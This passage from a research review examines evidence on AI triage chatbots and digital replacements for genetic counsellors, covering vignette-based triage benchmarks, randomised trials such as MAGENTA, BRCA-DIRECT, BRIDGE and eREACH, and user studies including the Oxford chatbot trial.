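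Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the answer format mattered, beginning with their own cases. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the free-answer runs. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. This looked like strong evidence that forcing models to choose a letter caused the failures.

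They then tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one version of each of the 60 original vignettes, in four formats. The formats used either the original wording or a rewrite in the style of a patient's message, which a doctor had checked against the original. For each wording, the model either chose a letter or answered in free text. Two other language models converted the free-text answers into letters for scoring.

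| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Acceptable answers on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 21% | 84.4% |

This time free text made the score worse. On the four emergency vignettes, the same six models could look three times as dangerous in one format as in another, but their accuracy on the whole set changed by only a few points.

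The free-text answers help to explain the 50%. Every answer that counted as under-triage recommended care soon, and none told the patient to stay at home or wait for weeks. For the diabetic patient with no test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. For the asthma patient with no test results, it was to go to an urgent care clinic or an emergency department within hours. The scale had no level for "today", and the scoring models had instructions to grade the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they put this advice in the "within 24–48 hours" category.

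About 60% of all free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model hadn't been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. The test ended after one message, but in a real conversation the patient could reply, and the advice might change.

### Why the reply does not settle the matter

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models in place of ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. The tests left out ChatGPT Health's own instructions and safeguards. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, so results from larger models can't rule out problems with it.

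It is also unfair to compare their 17% with the original 51.6%, because they ran only one version of each emergency vignette. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of those four versions, but four results are too few to tell whether it did worse than the six models, which under-triaged 8 of 48.

The requirement to answer with a letter can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors on the asthma vignette with test results. Given the original prompt, all six other models correctly recommended the emergency department in both of their runs. ChatGPT Health had the same letters to choose from but recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 versions.

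The asthma case is harder to judge without the test results. Most of the six models' combined runs under-triaged it in every format. The doctor who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed with the original view that it had to be an emergency. If that doctor is right, the 15 responses that ChatGPT Health "failed" on this vignette were reasonable. But this is one doctor's opinion against that of three, and the argument is much weaker for the version with test results, which show raised carbon dioxide.

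The comparison between formats is also limited because the models wrote a new answer in each format, so some of the free-text advice may have been less urgent, not just harder to score. For someone whose breathing is failing, "be seen today" is also not equivalent to "go now." This evidence doesn't show how often ChatGPT Health would have missed an emergency in ordinary use, and the 51.6% figure should not be used as an estimate of that rate.

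### How cautious should a tool be?

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that some errors in the ChatGPT Health study came from how the tool weighed missed emergencies against false alarms, not from poor medical judgement.

Their reasoning starts from the cost of each mistake. If a tool aims to keep the total cost of its mistakes as low as possible, it should send a patient to the emergency department whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds this threshold:

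cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed emergency)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Two tools with these thresholds could both estimate a 20% chance that a patient needs emergency care, but only the tool with the 9% threshold would send the patient to hospital.

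Yamin and colleagues reused the ChatGPT Health vignettes. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for its triage advice. In the earlier test, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, caught 94–100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in 12–28% of the other cases. These scores are impressive, but the emergency results come from the same four vignettes.

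When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, it sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital without raising more false alarms. A one-sentence instruction could therefore fix a good part of the problem, but it might not fix all of it. Judging by GPT-5-mini's probabilities, ChatGPT Health should have caught more emergencies even at its low rate of false alarms. Nobody can try the instruction on the version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, because it is no longer available.

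Human gatekeepers make the same trade-off, and clinics often write it into their protocols. Chatbot users usually don't know where the threshold lies. Yamin and colleagues found that it varied between models and between settings of the same model.

Tests on other sets of cases suggest that most recent chatbots lean towards caution, as the early symptom checkers did. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric vignettes with all the relevant facts in one message. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough. Their overall accuracy was only 42% to 72%, but 97% of their 786 errors were recommendations for more urgent care than the case required.

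The results for breathing problems are less reassuring. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three recent models on respiratory scenarios. Of each model's 50 responses about high-risk patients, the advice was not urgent enough in 4 (8%) from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 (16%) from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 (22%) from Grok 4.1. These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and their successors may do better.

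### When the tool has to ask questions

In most of these tests, the tool gets all the facts at once, whereas a nurse or doctor usually has to ask for them. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) instead reveals each case in up to three stages. Its 500 cases are adapted from medical conversations and patients' messages. At every stage, the model can ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a non-urgent doctor's visit or recommend urgent care.

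Suppose a user writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. The right response is to ask for more detail and give a brief safety warning. If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, they need emergency care. If they skipped a meal and soon felt better, they may need only to eat and rest.

The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages they had set aside. Their main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100. For each of the four actions, it combines how often the model takes the action when it should with how often the action is right when the model takes it. It gives the four actions equal weight, so a model can't score well by always recommending a doctor. Given only the patient's words, the models scored between 31 and 50. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to 47–63.

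The models performed worst when the right next step was to ask for more information. Only 19% of their responses did so without the instruction, and 33.5% did with it. Most often they recommended a non-urgent visit to a doctor instead. They did much better with urgent cases, recognising 73% without the instruction and 76% with it. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed only about 10% of the urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 57% of the cases where the right answer was self-care or a request for more information.

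The scoring may again explain some of this. GPT-5.5 had to reduce each reply to one action, and many replies mixed advice, warnings and questions. When two people checked a sample of its decisions, one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. GPT-5.5 had also helped to write the cases and was one of the 11 models tested. The researchers also capped the length of replies, which may have cut off late advice in about 9% of them. Still, a reply that puts its one important question after three paragraphs of advice may well confuse a dizzy person, so it is reasonable for a test to penalise it.

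These models can also ask good questions. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it scored 80% against 47% on more typical emergency department cases. By contrast, doctors were about twice as accurate as symptom checkers in the comparison that followed Semigran's study.

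The comparison on the hardest cases somewhat favors the system. Such patients would normally see specialists or a team, and the study tested no specialists, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). This objection is weaker for the typical emergency cases, where MAI-DxO also won easily.

IT之家 also reports that much of the system's ability came from the underlying models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. GPT-5.5 had a mediocre score in CARE-Bench. One test measures diagnosis and the other measures the choice of next step, but the results suggest that a capable model may need a system that makes it gather information before it answers. A person using an ordinary chatbot doesn't necessarily get such a system, and can't order a blood test if the chatbot suggests one.

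MAI-DxO's results also come from a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

### What a written case leaves out

The writer of a vignette does part of the gatekeeper's work by deciding which facts matter. The asthma patient's message gives the number of inhaler doses and the hours of wheezing, while a real patient might write only that their chest feels tight and they can't sleep. Patients did not describe their own symptoms to the chatbot in any of the language-model studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed.

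Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was therefore easy, and cite an Oxford experiment in which members of the public left out symptoms and misapplied good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask a real patient for the missing facts. Both effects are plausible, but a written case can't show which is larger, because it involves no patient who could forget a symptom or answer a question.

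A vignette also ends when the tool gives its advice, so it can't show whether the reader understands or believes it. If a tool tells two people with asthma to "be seen today", one might leave for the hospital at once and the other might wait until after work. The same advice would be safe for the first person but might not be for the second.

Written cases don't show what a person would have done without the tool. If someone with a sore throat was going to see a doctor anyway, unnecessary advice to see one doesn't cause an extra visit. Advice that a study scores as under-triage could still get someone with chest pain to a doctor sooner if they had been planning to go to bed.

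## Trials that took the genetic counsellor out

Randomised trials of genetic testing can show how people fare without a professional, which written cases can't. Researchers randomly assigned people either to speak to a genetic counsellor or to get their information from a website, video or chatbot. The groups should therefore be alike in other respects, so a clear difference between them afterwards is probably due to the counsellor.

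In the trial closest to the consumer market, people understood their results much better when they heard them from a counsellor. Haga, Barry and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of delivery models on understanding genomic risk for type 2 diabetes*, gave 300 members of the public a genetic estimate of their risk of diabetes. Some heard the result in person from a certified counsellor, and the rest read it on the testing company's website. When asked whether their genetic risk was higher than, lower than or the same as the population's, 72% of the counsellor group answered correctly, against 47% of the website group. Guessing would get about a third right. The counsellor group was also better at reporting the risk printed in their results (69% against 49%).

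According to a 2017 review by Stewart, Wesselius and colleagues, *Behavioural changes, sharing behaviour and psychological responses*, 72% of these respondents had a degree, so they were unlikely to have struggled with reading. They answered within a week of getting their results, so they had little time to forget them.

### How a non-inferiority trial works

Most of the later trials were designed to show that people do about as well without a counsellor. An ordinary trial is a poor way to show this, because one with only ten people in each group would probably find no significant difference even if counselling helped a great deal.

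A non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that the new method is unacceptably worse and looks for evidence against it. Before seeing any results, the researchers fix a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They calculate the difference between the groups and its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. If the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin, the new method is non-inferior. If the interval crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive.

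The result of BRCA-DIRECT, a British trial in women with breast cancer, depended on its non-inferiority margin. Torr, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *BRCA-DIRECT digital pathway for diagnostic germline genetic testing*, gave the women a 14-point quiz about genetic testing and set the margin at 1.40 points. Women who had read about the test online scored 8.15 on average, and women who had spoken to a counsellor scored 9.22. The difference was 1.07 points, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.39. The upper limit was just below the margin, so the website was non-inferior, but the interval also excluded zero, so the women who used the website did know less on average. With a margin of 1.3 points, the same data would have been inconclusive.

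Researchers have to judge how much knowledge patients can acceptably lose in exchange for a quicker or cheaper service, because no calculation can settle it. They may take this margin from an earlier trial, choose a difference that statisticians conventionally call small, or work backwards from the number of patients they can recruit. The last method is the weakest, because the size of a trial has no bearing on how large a loss would matter to a patient.

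### Distress without counselling

MAGENTA, the largest of these trials, tested whether women became more distressed if they did not have to speak to a counsellor. It recruited 3,839 American women through social and traditional media. Most had a personal or family history of breast or ovarian cancer, and 714 had a relative with a known harmful variant.

*MAGENTA (Making Genetic testing accessible)* (Rayes, Bowen and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which every woman watched a five-minute video, posted a saliva sample and received an online report on 19 genes. One group had to speak to a counsellor by phone before and after the test. A second group was required to have only the call before, a third only the call after, and a fourth neither. Any woman could ask for a call, and everyone with a harmful variant had one after the result.

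The main outcome was distress about cancer risk three months after the result. The non-inferiority margin was 4 points, taken from an earlier trial of telephone counselling. This is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Among women with a personal or family history, all three groups with less counselling were non-inferior to the group with both calls. *An alternative model for genetic testing delivery proposed with posttest counselling*, a summary from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), reports that anxiety, depression and regret also did not differ significantly. This is much stronger evidence than follow-up of paying customers, which has no comparison group.

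The two groups that could skip the pre-test call were the most likely to complete testing. Elizabeth Swisher, who led the trial, concluded that many counselling rules "actually represent barriers to testing". In UW Medicine's *Skipping counseling doesn't raise cancer gene test distress*, she compares these rules with the compulsory counselling that came with HIV tests in the 1980s, when, as she remembers it, only highly educated white men got tested.

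MAGENTA can't show whether dropping the rules would reach the people who missed out on testing, because about 95% of its participants were White and 89% had at least some college education (Lee, McLeod and colleagues, 2025, *An eHealth Delivery Alternative for Cancer Genetic Testing for Hereditary Predisposition*). The trial shows that a compulsory call put off some educated women who had already volunteered for a test.

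### Website or phone call

BRCA-DIRECT enrolled 1,140 women at five breast units in Manchester and London. Half were assigned to read 21 screens of text and diagrams on a website, written to match a standard counselling appointment, and half to have the appointment by phone. Torr and colleagues found a small loss of knowledge but almost no difference in how the women felt. On an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, the website group scored 0.5 points higher, well within the margin of 3, and satisfaction was the same in both groups.

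The knowledge gap of about one question in 14 is much smaller than the one Haga and colleagues found. Torr and colleagues' material may have been better because they developed it with patients, whereas Haga's participants used a company's own website. The task was also easier in one respect, because Torr's participants answered a quiz on general facts about genetic testing, while Haga's had to make sense of their own risk.

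More women in the website group agreed to have the test (90.8% against 84.7% in the phone group), but some of the difference may be due to chance. In the phone group 85 women never consented, compared with 54 in the website group, a gap of 31. Only 14 women in the whole trial withdrew after receiving the information, so at least 17 of the 31 must come from women who dropped out earlier, while registering or during the first online tasks. Participants learned which group they were in only after those tasks. The median wait for results was 49 days in both groups.

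The clearer benefit is that a clinic can offer the test to far more people. Fewer than 20% of the women would have qualified under the NHS's current rules, and about half of the harmful variants were in women who would not have qualified. But an online service can leave out people without internet access. Among women in Manchester who declined to take part and had not already had the test, more than a third gave this as the main reason.

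### A scripted chatbot

In the BRIDGE trial, Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues (2024) compared genetic counsellors with a chatbot (*Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models*). They used software to search the records of two American health systems for patients without cancer whose family history qualified them for genetic testing. They then messaged 3,073 of these patients, inviting half to book an appointment with a counsellor and the other half to chat with the chatbot.

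This was an equivalence trial, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie between two margins, so that the new method is neither much worse nor much better. The margins came from sample size calculations.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Counsellor | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the chat or appointment | 25.7% | 23.8% | 2.0 (−1.1 to 5.0) | 11 |
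| Completed genetic testing | 12.3% | 13.6% | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.1) | 5 |

Both main outcomes met the test for equivalence, but the margin for the share of people tested was generous. It allowed a fall of 5 percentage points from 13.6%, which would mean over a third fewer people got tested. The chatbot group had fewer tests ordered (15.0% against 18.1%), and the trial did not establish equivalence on that outcome.

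The chatbot in BRIDGE did not lead more people to get tested, whereas leaving out the first call in MAGENTA seems to have done so. The women in MAGENTA had come forward for a test. BRIDGE's patients received an unexpected message, and about three-quarters of them completed neither a chat nor an appointment. A more convenient service may help people who already want a test but do little to interest others.

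Kaphingst and colleagues did not compare what patients understood or felt. They cite a smaller trial in which women with breast cancer had similar knowledge and satisfaction whether they used a chatbot or saw a counsellor.

### Removing both conversations

eREACH went further than the other trials by putting even harmful results on a screen. Its patients had advanced or metastatic breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer, and a genetic result could determine which drugs they received. One group met a counsellor both before the test and for the result. Two groups had a digital version of one of these meetings, and a fourth had digital versions of both.

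The preprint *eREACH* reports on a trial of 229 patients that replaced one or both meetings with a genetic counsellor with a digital alternative. Replacing one meeting was non-inferior for all short-term patient-reported outcomes, including knowledge and anxiety. Replacing both was non-inferior for everything except knowledge, where the result was inconclusive. Angela Bradbury, who presented the trial, says in The ASCO Post's *Angela R. Bradbury, MD, on Genetic Testing Approach* (2025) that the differences may be too small to matter clinically, and that the fully digital version may suit some patients.

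That is reasonable, but the trial was small and its test was lenient. Lee and colleagues, who published the plan, first aimed for 560 patients, then cut the target to about 240 when recruitment was slow. They chose a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation because statisticians often call an effect of that size small. In their simulations, with 60 patients in each group, the planned test had a 25% chance of passing the digital versions even if all three were worse by exactly that margin. MAGENTA was designed to keep the risk of a false pass to 2.5% across its three comparisons.

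Fewer patients completed the first step when it was digital, the opposite of what happened in BRCA-DIRECT. Some patients also seemed to benefit more from a counsellor than others. Patients in poorer areas became less anxious if they met a counsellor before the test, while rural patients learned more from the digital version. Women's anxiety fell more when a counsellor gave the result, and men's fell more when they read it on a screen. With only about 20 men in each group, differences like these can easily arise by chance, so larger trials are needed before they can guide who needs a counsellor.

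Two prostate cancer trials fit the overall pattern. Lee and colleagues report that in both, digital education before the test was non-inferior to counselling, and a counsellor gave the results.

### A missing conversation and a missing check

These trials removed conversations with a counsellor, which can inform and reassure patients, but kept most of the human checks that let a professional catch errors in time.

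| Trial | Who took part | What replaced the conversation | What professionals still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGENTA | Women whose own or family history met set rules | A video and an online report | Counselled everyone with a harmful variant and anyone who asked |
| BRCA-DIRECT | Breast cancer patients whom hospital staff invited | 21 screens of text and diagrams | Gave every positive result and ran a weekday hotline |
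| BRIDGE | Patients whose family history met national guidelines | A scripted chatbot | Confirmed each decision to test and answered questions the script did not cover |
| eREACH | Patients with advanced cancer | Interactive web pages | Reviewed each patient's history, choice of test and result, and spoke to anyone who asked |

The laboratories were another safeguard. BRCA-DIRECT used an NHS-accredited laboratory that sequenced whole genes, and BRIDGE and eREACH used commercial clinical laboratories. Patients in these trials were therefore much less likely to get a false positive than people who search their raw data for rare variants.

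Both groups had these safeguards, so comparing people with and without a counsellor can't show how much the safeguards helped. The trials show that many people can do without a conversation with a counsellor if someone competent has chosen the test, run it properly and stepped in when the result was serious. The clearest case is eREACH, where a patient in the fully digital group might never speak to a counsellor, but a counsellor and a colleague had reviewed the result before the patient saw it.

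One objection is that the conversation with a counsellor was partly a check. MAGENTA's counsellors went over each woman's family history before the test and watched for signs of distress. According to *Identification of Patients at Elevated Cancer Risk*, research has found that counselling before a test makes patients more likely to get the right one. *Call to action for genetic counseling research in hereditary cancer* points out that MAGENTA could not measure this effect. That matters less than it might, because every woman in MAGENTA had the same 19-gene test, which left little room for ordering the wrong one. In eREACH, where patients chose between tests, a counsellor phoned anyone whose choice looked unsuitable.

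MAGENTA did remove the check on how women understood a negative or uncertain result. Women in two of the groups could read such a result online and never discuss it with anyone. Some may have taken a negative result as an all-clear despite having several relatives with cancer. The trial's main outcome, distress, would not have revealed this, since a falsely reassured woman feels little distress. The researchers planned to follow up on cancer screening and on what women told their relatives, which would be better measures of false reassurance.

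None of the trials was designed to detect rare harms. BRCA-DIRECT found a harmful variant in 30 of 999 women, far too few to compare what happened to carriers in the two groups.

Keeping the checks took little of the professionals' time. Counsellors in BRCA-DIRECT had to give only the positive results in person or by phone, and these were 3% of the total. The recorded hotline calls totalled about 24 hours for 1,140 women, and only 50 of the 324 calls were about clinical matters.

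### From a script to an AI assistant

An AI assistant could replace the same conversations, but it would work differently from the tools in these trials. Experts wrote BRIDGE's chatbot script in advance, and any patient question it did not cover went to the genetics team. Reviewers can read a script like this in full, and fixing a mistake fixes it for every patient. An AI assistant writes a new answer each time and usually has no team to pass a hard question to.

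Even in BRIDGE, only 41 of the 391 people who finished the chatbot conversation typed a question of their own (Yi, Kaiser-Jackson and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services*). Their odds of choosing a test were about half those of people who didn't ask one. They may have learned something that gave them a good reason to decline, or the answers may have left their doubts unresolved. The study's data can't show which explanation applies, although an assistant's answers would matter most to this group.

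*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) tested four chatbots on 222 primary care questions and classed 5% to 13% of answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The chatbots included GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current models may well do better. But an assistant, unlike 21 fixed screens, can explain a point again in simpler words, so it might close the knowledge gap that BRCA-DIRECT found.

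In a survey reported by NSGC, the professional society for American genetic counsellors, 358 of 383 patients who had just seen a counsellor said they could not have got the same information from an AI chatbot. Those patients were imagining a chatbot, whereas patients in BRIDGE used a real one, and only eight of those who started the chat asked to meet a counsellor.

The bigger difference is the clinical support behind the tool. If an assistant inside a clinic's testing service had the same laboratory, eligibility rules and counsellors behind it as the tools in these trials, their results would be a fair guide to what to expect. But when someone at home pastes a worrying line of raw data into a general chatbot, no professional has chosen the test or confirmed the variant, and none will call if the answer is wrong.

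Researchers are now testing assistants with more safeguards. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, published in June 2026, describes a chatbot called Alex that draws on a limited store of information and refers patients to staff when it can't answer. The researchers found no incorrect information in its chat logs, but the study was small, and a randomised trial at more than 19 sites is still in planning. *A Randomized Hybrid Type I Effectiveness-Implementation Study of an eHealth Delivery Alternative* describes a larger successor to eREACH that will measure uptake, knowledge and anxiety in ordinary clinical patients, as well as whether they go for screening and tell their relatives.

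## Experiments with people using a symptom checker or chatbot

Researchers test whether symptom checkers and chatbots improve people's decisions by giving members of the public a medical case, asking what they think is wrong and what they would do, and comparing their answers with and without a tool.

### Before and after an internet search

An early experiment tested ordinary internet searches. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, asked 5,000 American adults to imagine that a close relative had the symptoms in a short written case. Participants listed up to three likely diagnoses and said how soon the relative should see a doctor, if at all. They then searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes and answered again.

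The search helped a little with diagnosis and not at all with triage. The share of people with the right diagnosis on their list rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. The share who correctly put the case in the more urgent or less urgent half of the scale went from 74.5% to 74.1%. Most people kept their first answer. Of the 640 who changed their minds about urgency, 311 went from wrong to right and 329 from right to wrong.

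The participants became neither worse at triage nor more anxious after searching, although some governments had run "Don't Google It" campaigns to keep people from looking up their symptoms. Their diagnoses improved slightly, but everyone in the experiment searched, so the improvement could have come from thinking about the case a second time.

People could also choose the right action without knowing the cause. Before searching, they correctly diagnosed 40.4% of the emergencies but put 87.0% of them in the urgent half of the scale. A tool that improves people's diagnoses may therefore do little to improve their decisions about care.

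### A symptom checker and ChatGPT

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment conducted in March 2024 with 600 people in Germany. Each participant read a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem themselves. They then read advice on the case from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and chose again.

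| Share of correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Patient could treat it at home | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Patient needed a doctor, but not as an emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |

Most of the gain with Ada came from cases that the patient could treat at home. Before seeing any advice, people wanted professional care for nearly all of these cases. Ada's advice led more people to choose self-care for them, while ChatGPT's advice led fewer to. Both groups recognised more emergencies afterwards, but so few people had an emergency case that this could be chance. ChatGPT's advice failed to help mainly because it made people more cautious, which wastes appointments but is less dangerous than keeping sick people at home.

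The researchers entered the symptoms into both tools themselves, so participants could not leave any out. They had also picked Ada because it was one of the best symptom checkers in earlier studies. Ada gave the right advice on 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and people who read its advice came fairly close to that accuracy. A weaker checker might have helped less or done harm.

Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people, mostly friends and relatives of the interviewers or people they knew, who thought aloud while using one of the tools. Those who were sure of their own view often saw no need for more information. Others checked the advice against their own experience and accepted it if it fitted. When the advice contradicted what they believed, or listed too many possibilities, some gave up weighing it and decided to see a doctor soon. One ChatGPT user was fairly sure a problem wasn't urgent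 but lost that confidence when the answer began with the worst diagnoses. The same thing may have happened in the trial, where 39 people chose more urgent care after reading ChatGPT's advice and 11 chose less urgent care.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had people talk to chatbots themselves. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave most of them two medical scenarios each from a set of ten. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers), and could ask it as much as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

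Everyone then chose one of five actions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an accident and emergency department (A&E), or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models, with no person involved.

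| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model alone chose the right action | A relevant condition came up when people used the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People who used these models did much worse than the models did alone. In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers and gave the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

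The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had flagged. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in how often it chose the right action. About 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

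The gap between the models alone and people using them was smaller for decisions about care than the contrast between 95% and a third suggests. The models alone chose the right action only 56% of the time on average, so people who followed them perfectly would still have been wrong in nearly half of cases. People using Llama 3 did not do significantly worse on this question than Llama 3 did alone. The scoring was also strict, because choosing A&E counted as an error if the doctors had chosen an ambulance.

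The scoring of conditions may have favoured the chatbots. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so answers that listed more conditions had more chances to be right. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while the chatbots mentioned 2.21 per conversation.

### Where the accuracy was lost

Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for the conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. Averaged over the three models, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of answers when the models had the whole scenario, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The share fell by roughly another 35 points between the chatbots' suggestions and people's final answers.

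The earlier loss occurred partly because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. For example, a participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

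Another scenario shows how much one missing fact can matter. A 20-year-old electrical engineering student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The text also describes his lifestyle and medical history, because the researchers wanted participants to work out for themselves which details were important.

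Two participants asked GPT-4o about this case. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second person left out the detail that points most clearly to a bleed. GPT-4o's advice was still bad, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. A triage nurse would probably have asked how quickly the pain started, and GPT-4o could have asked too.

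Other misleading answers had less to do with the user. In two conversations the chatbot gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user provided more details. In two more it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Some users recovered from such mistakes. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic (severe pain, usually from a kidney stone), the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

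The larger loss came later, when people had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. Only 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those in people's final answers. Participants were barely better at picking out the relevant conditions than if they had chosen from the chatbot's list at random. It would be unfair to blame this entirely on people ignoring good advice, because two out of three suggestions were wrong and people with no medical training had little basis for choosing among them. The count also included every condition a chatbot named, so some of the "correct suggestions" may have been passing mentions.

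### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Testing a chatbot on hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. They gave GPT-4o the text of each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three chatbots ten times per scenario. These 300 simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

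For the choice of action, the simulation only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people using the same chatbot scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores. Had it predicted difficulty well, the simulation could have been useful even if it was always too optimistic.

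The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real participants differed in what they noticed, what they typed and what they believed. Some asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions. GPT-4o probably still picks out the symptoms that matter even when instructed to have no medical knowledge, so its messages are likely to be more useful to another model than a worried person's would be.

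Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

### Objections to the trial

The participants were not ill. A real patient knows where it hurts, can answer questions that a scenario's author never thought of, and has a stronger reason to read the advice carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25. But real patients may also be frightened or in pain, so it isn't clear whether they would do better or worse.

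One older trial did involve patients, although it tested search engines rather than chatbots. *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (Martin, Quaye and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 300 people in emergency department waiting rooms either to search Google about their symptoms or not to search. All had new symptoms that staff had judged less urgent. About 28% of those who searched listed at least two of the clinician's top three diagnoses, against 24% of those who didn't, a difference well within what chance could produce. Searching therefore showed no clear benefit even among people who were ill. But the typical search lasted under four minutes, and nearly half the patients had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

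All three models also date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a co-author of the Oxford trial replies that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Tests that use only written cases can't settle this, because they involve no users.

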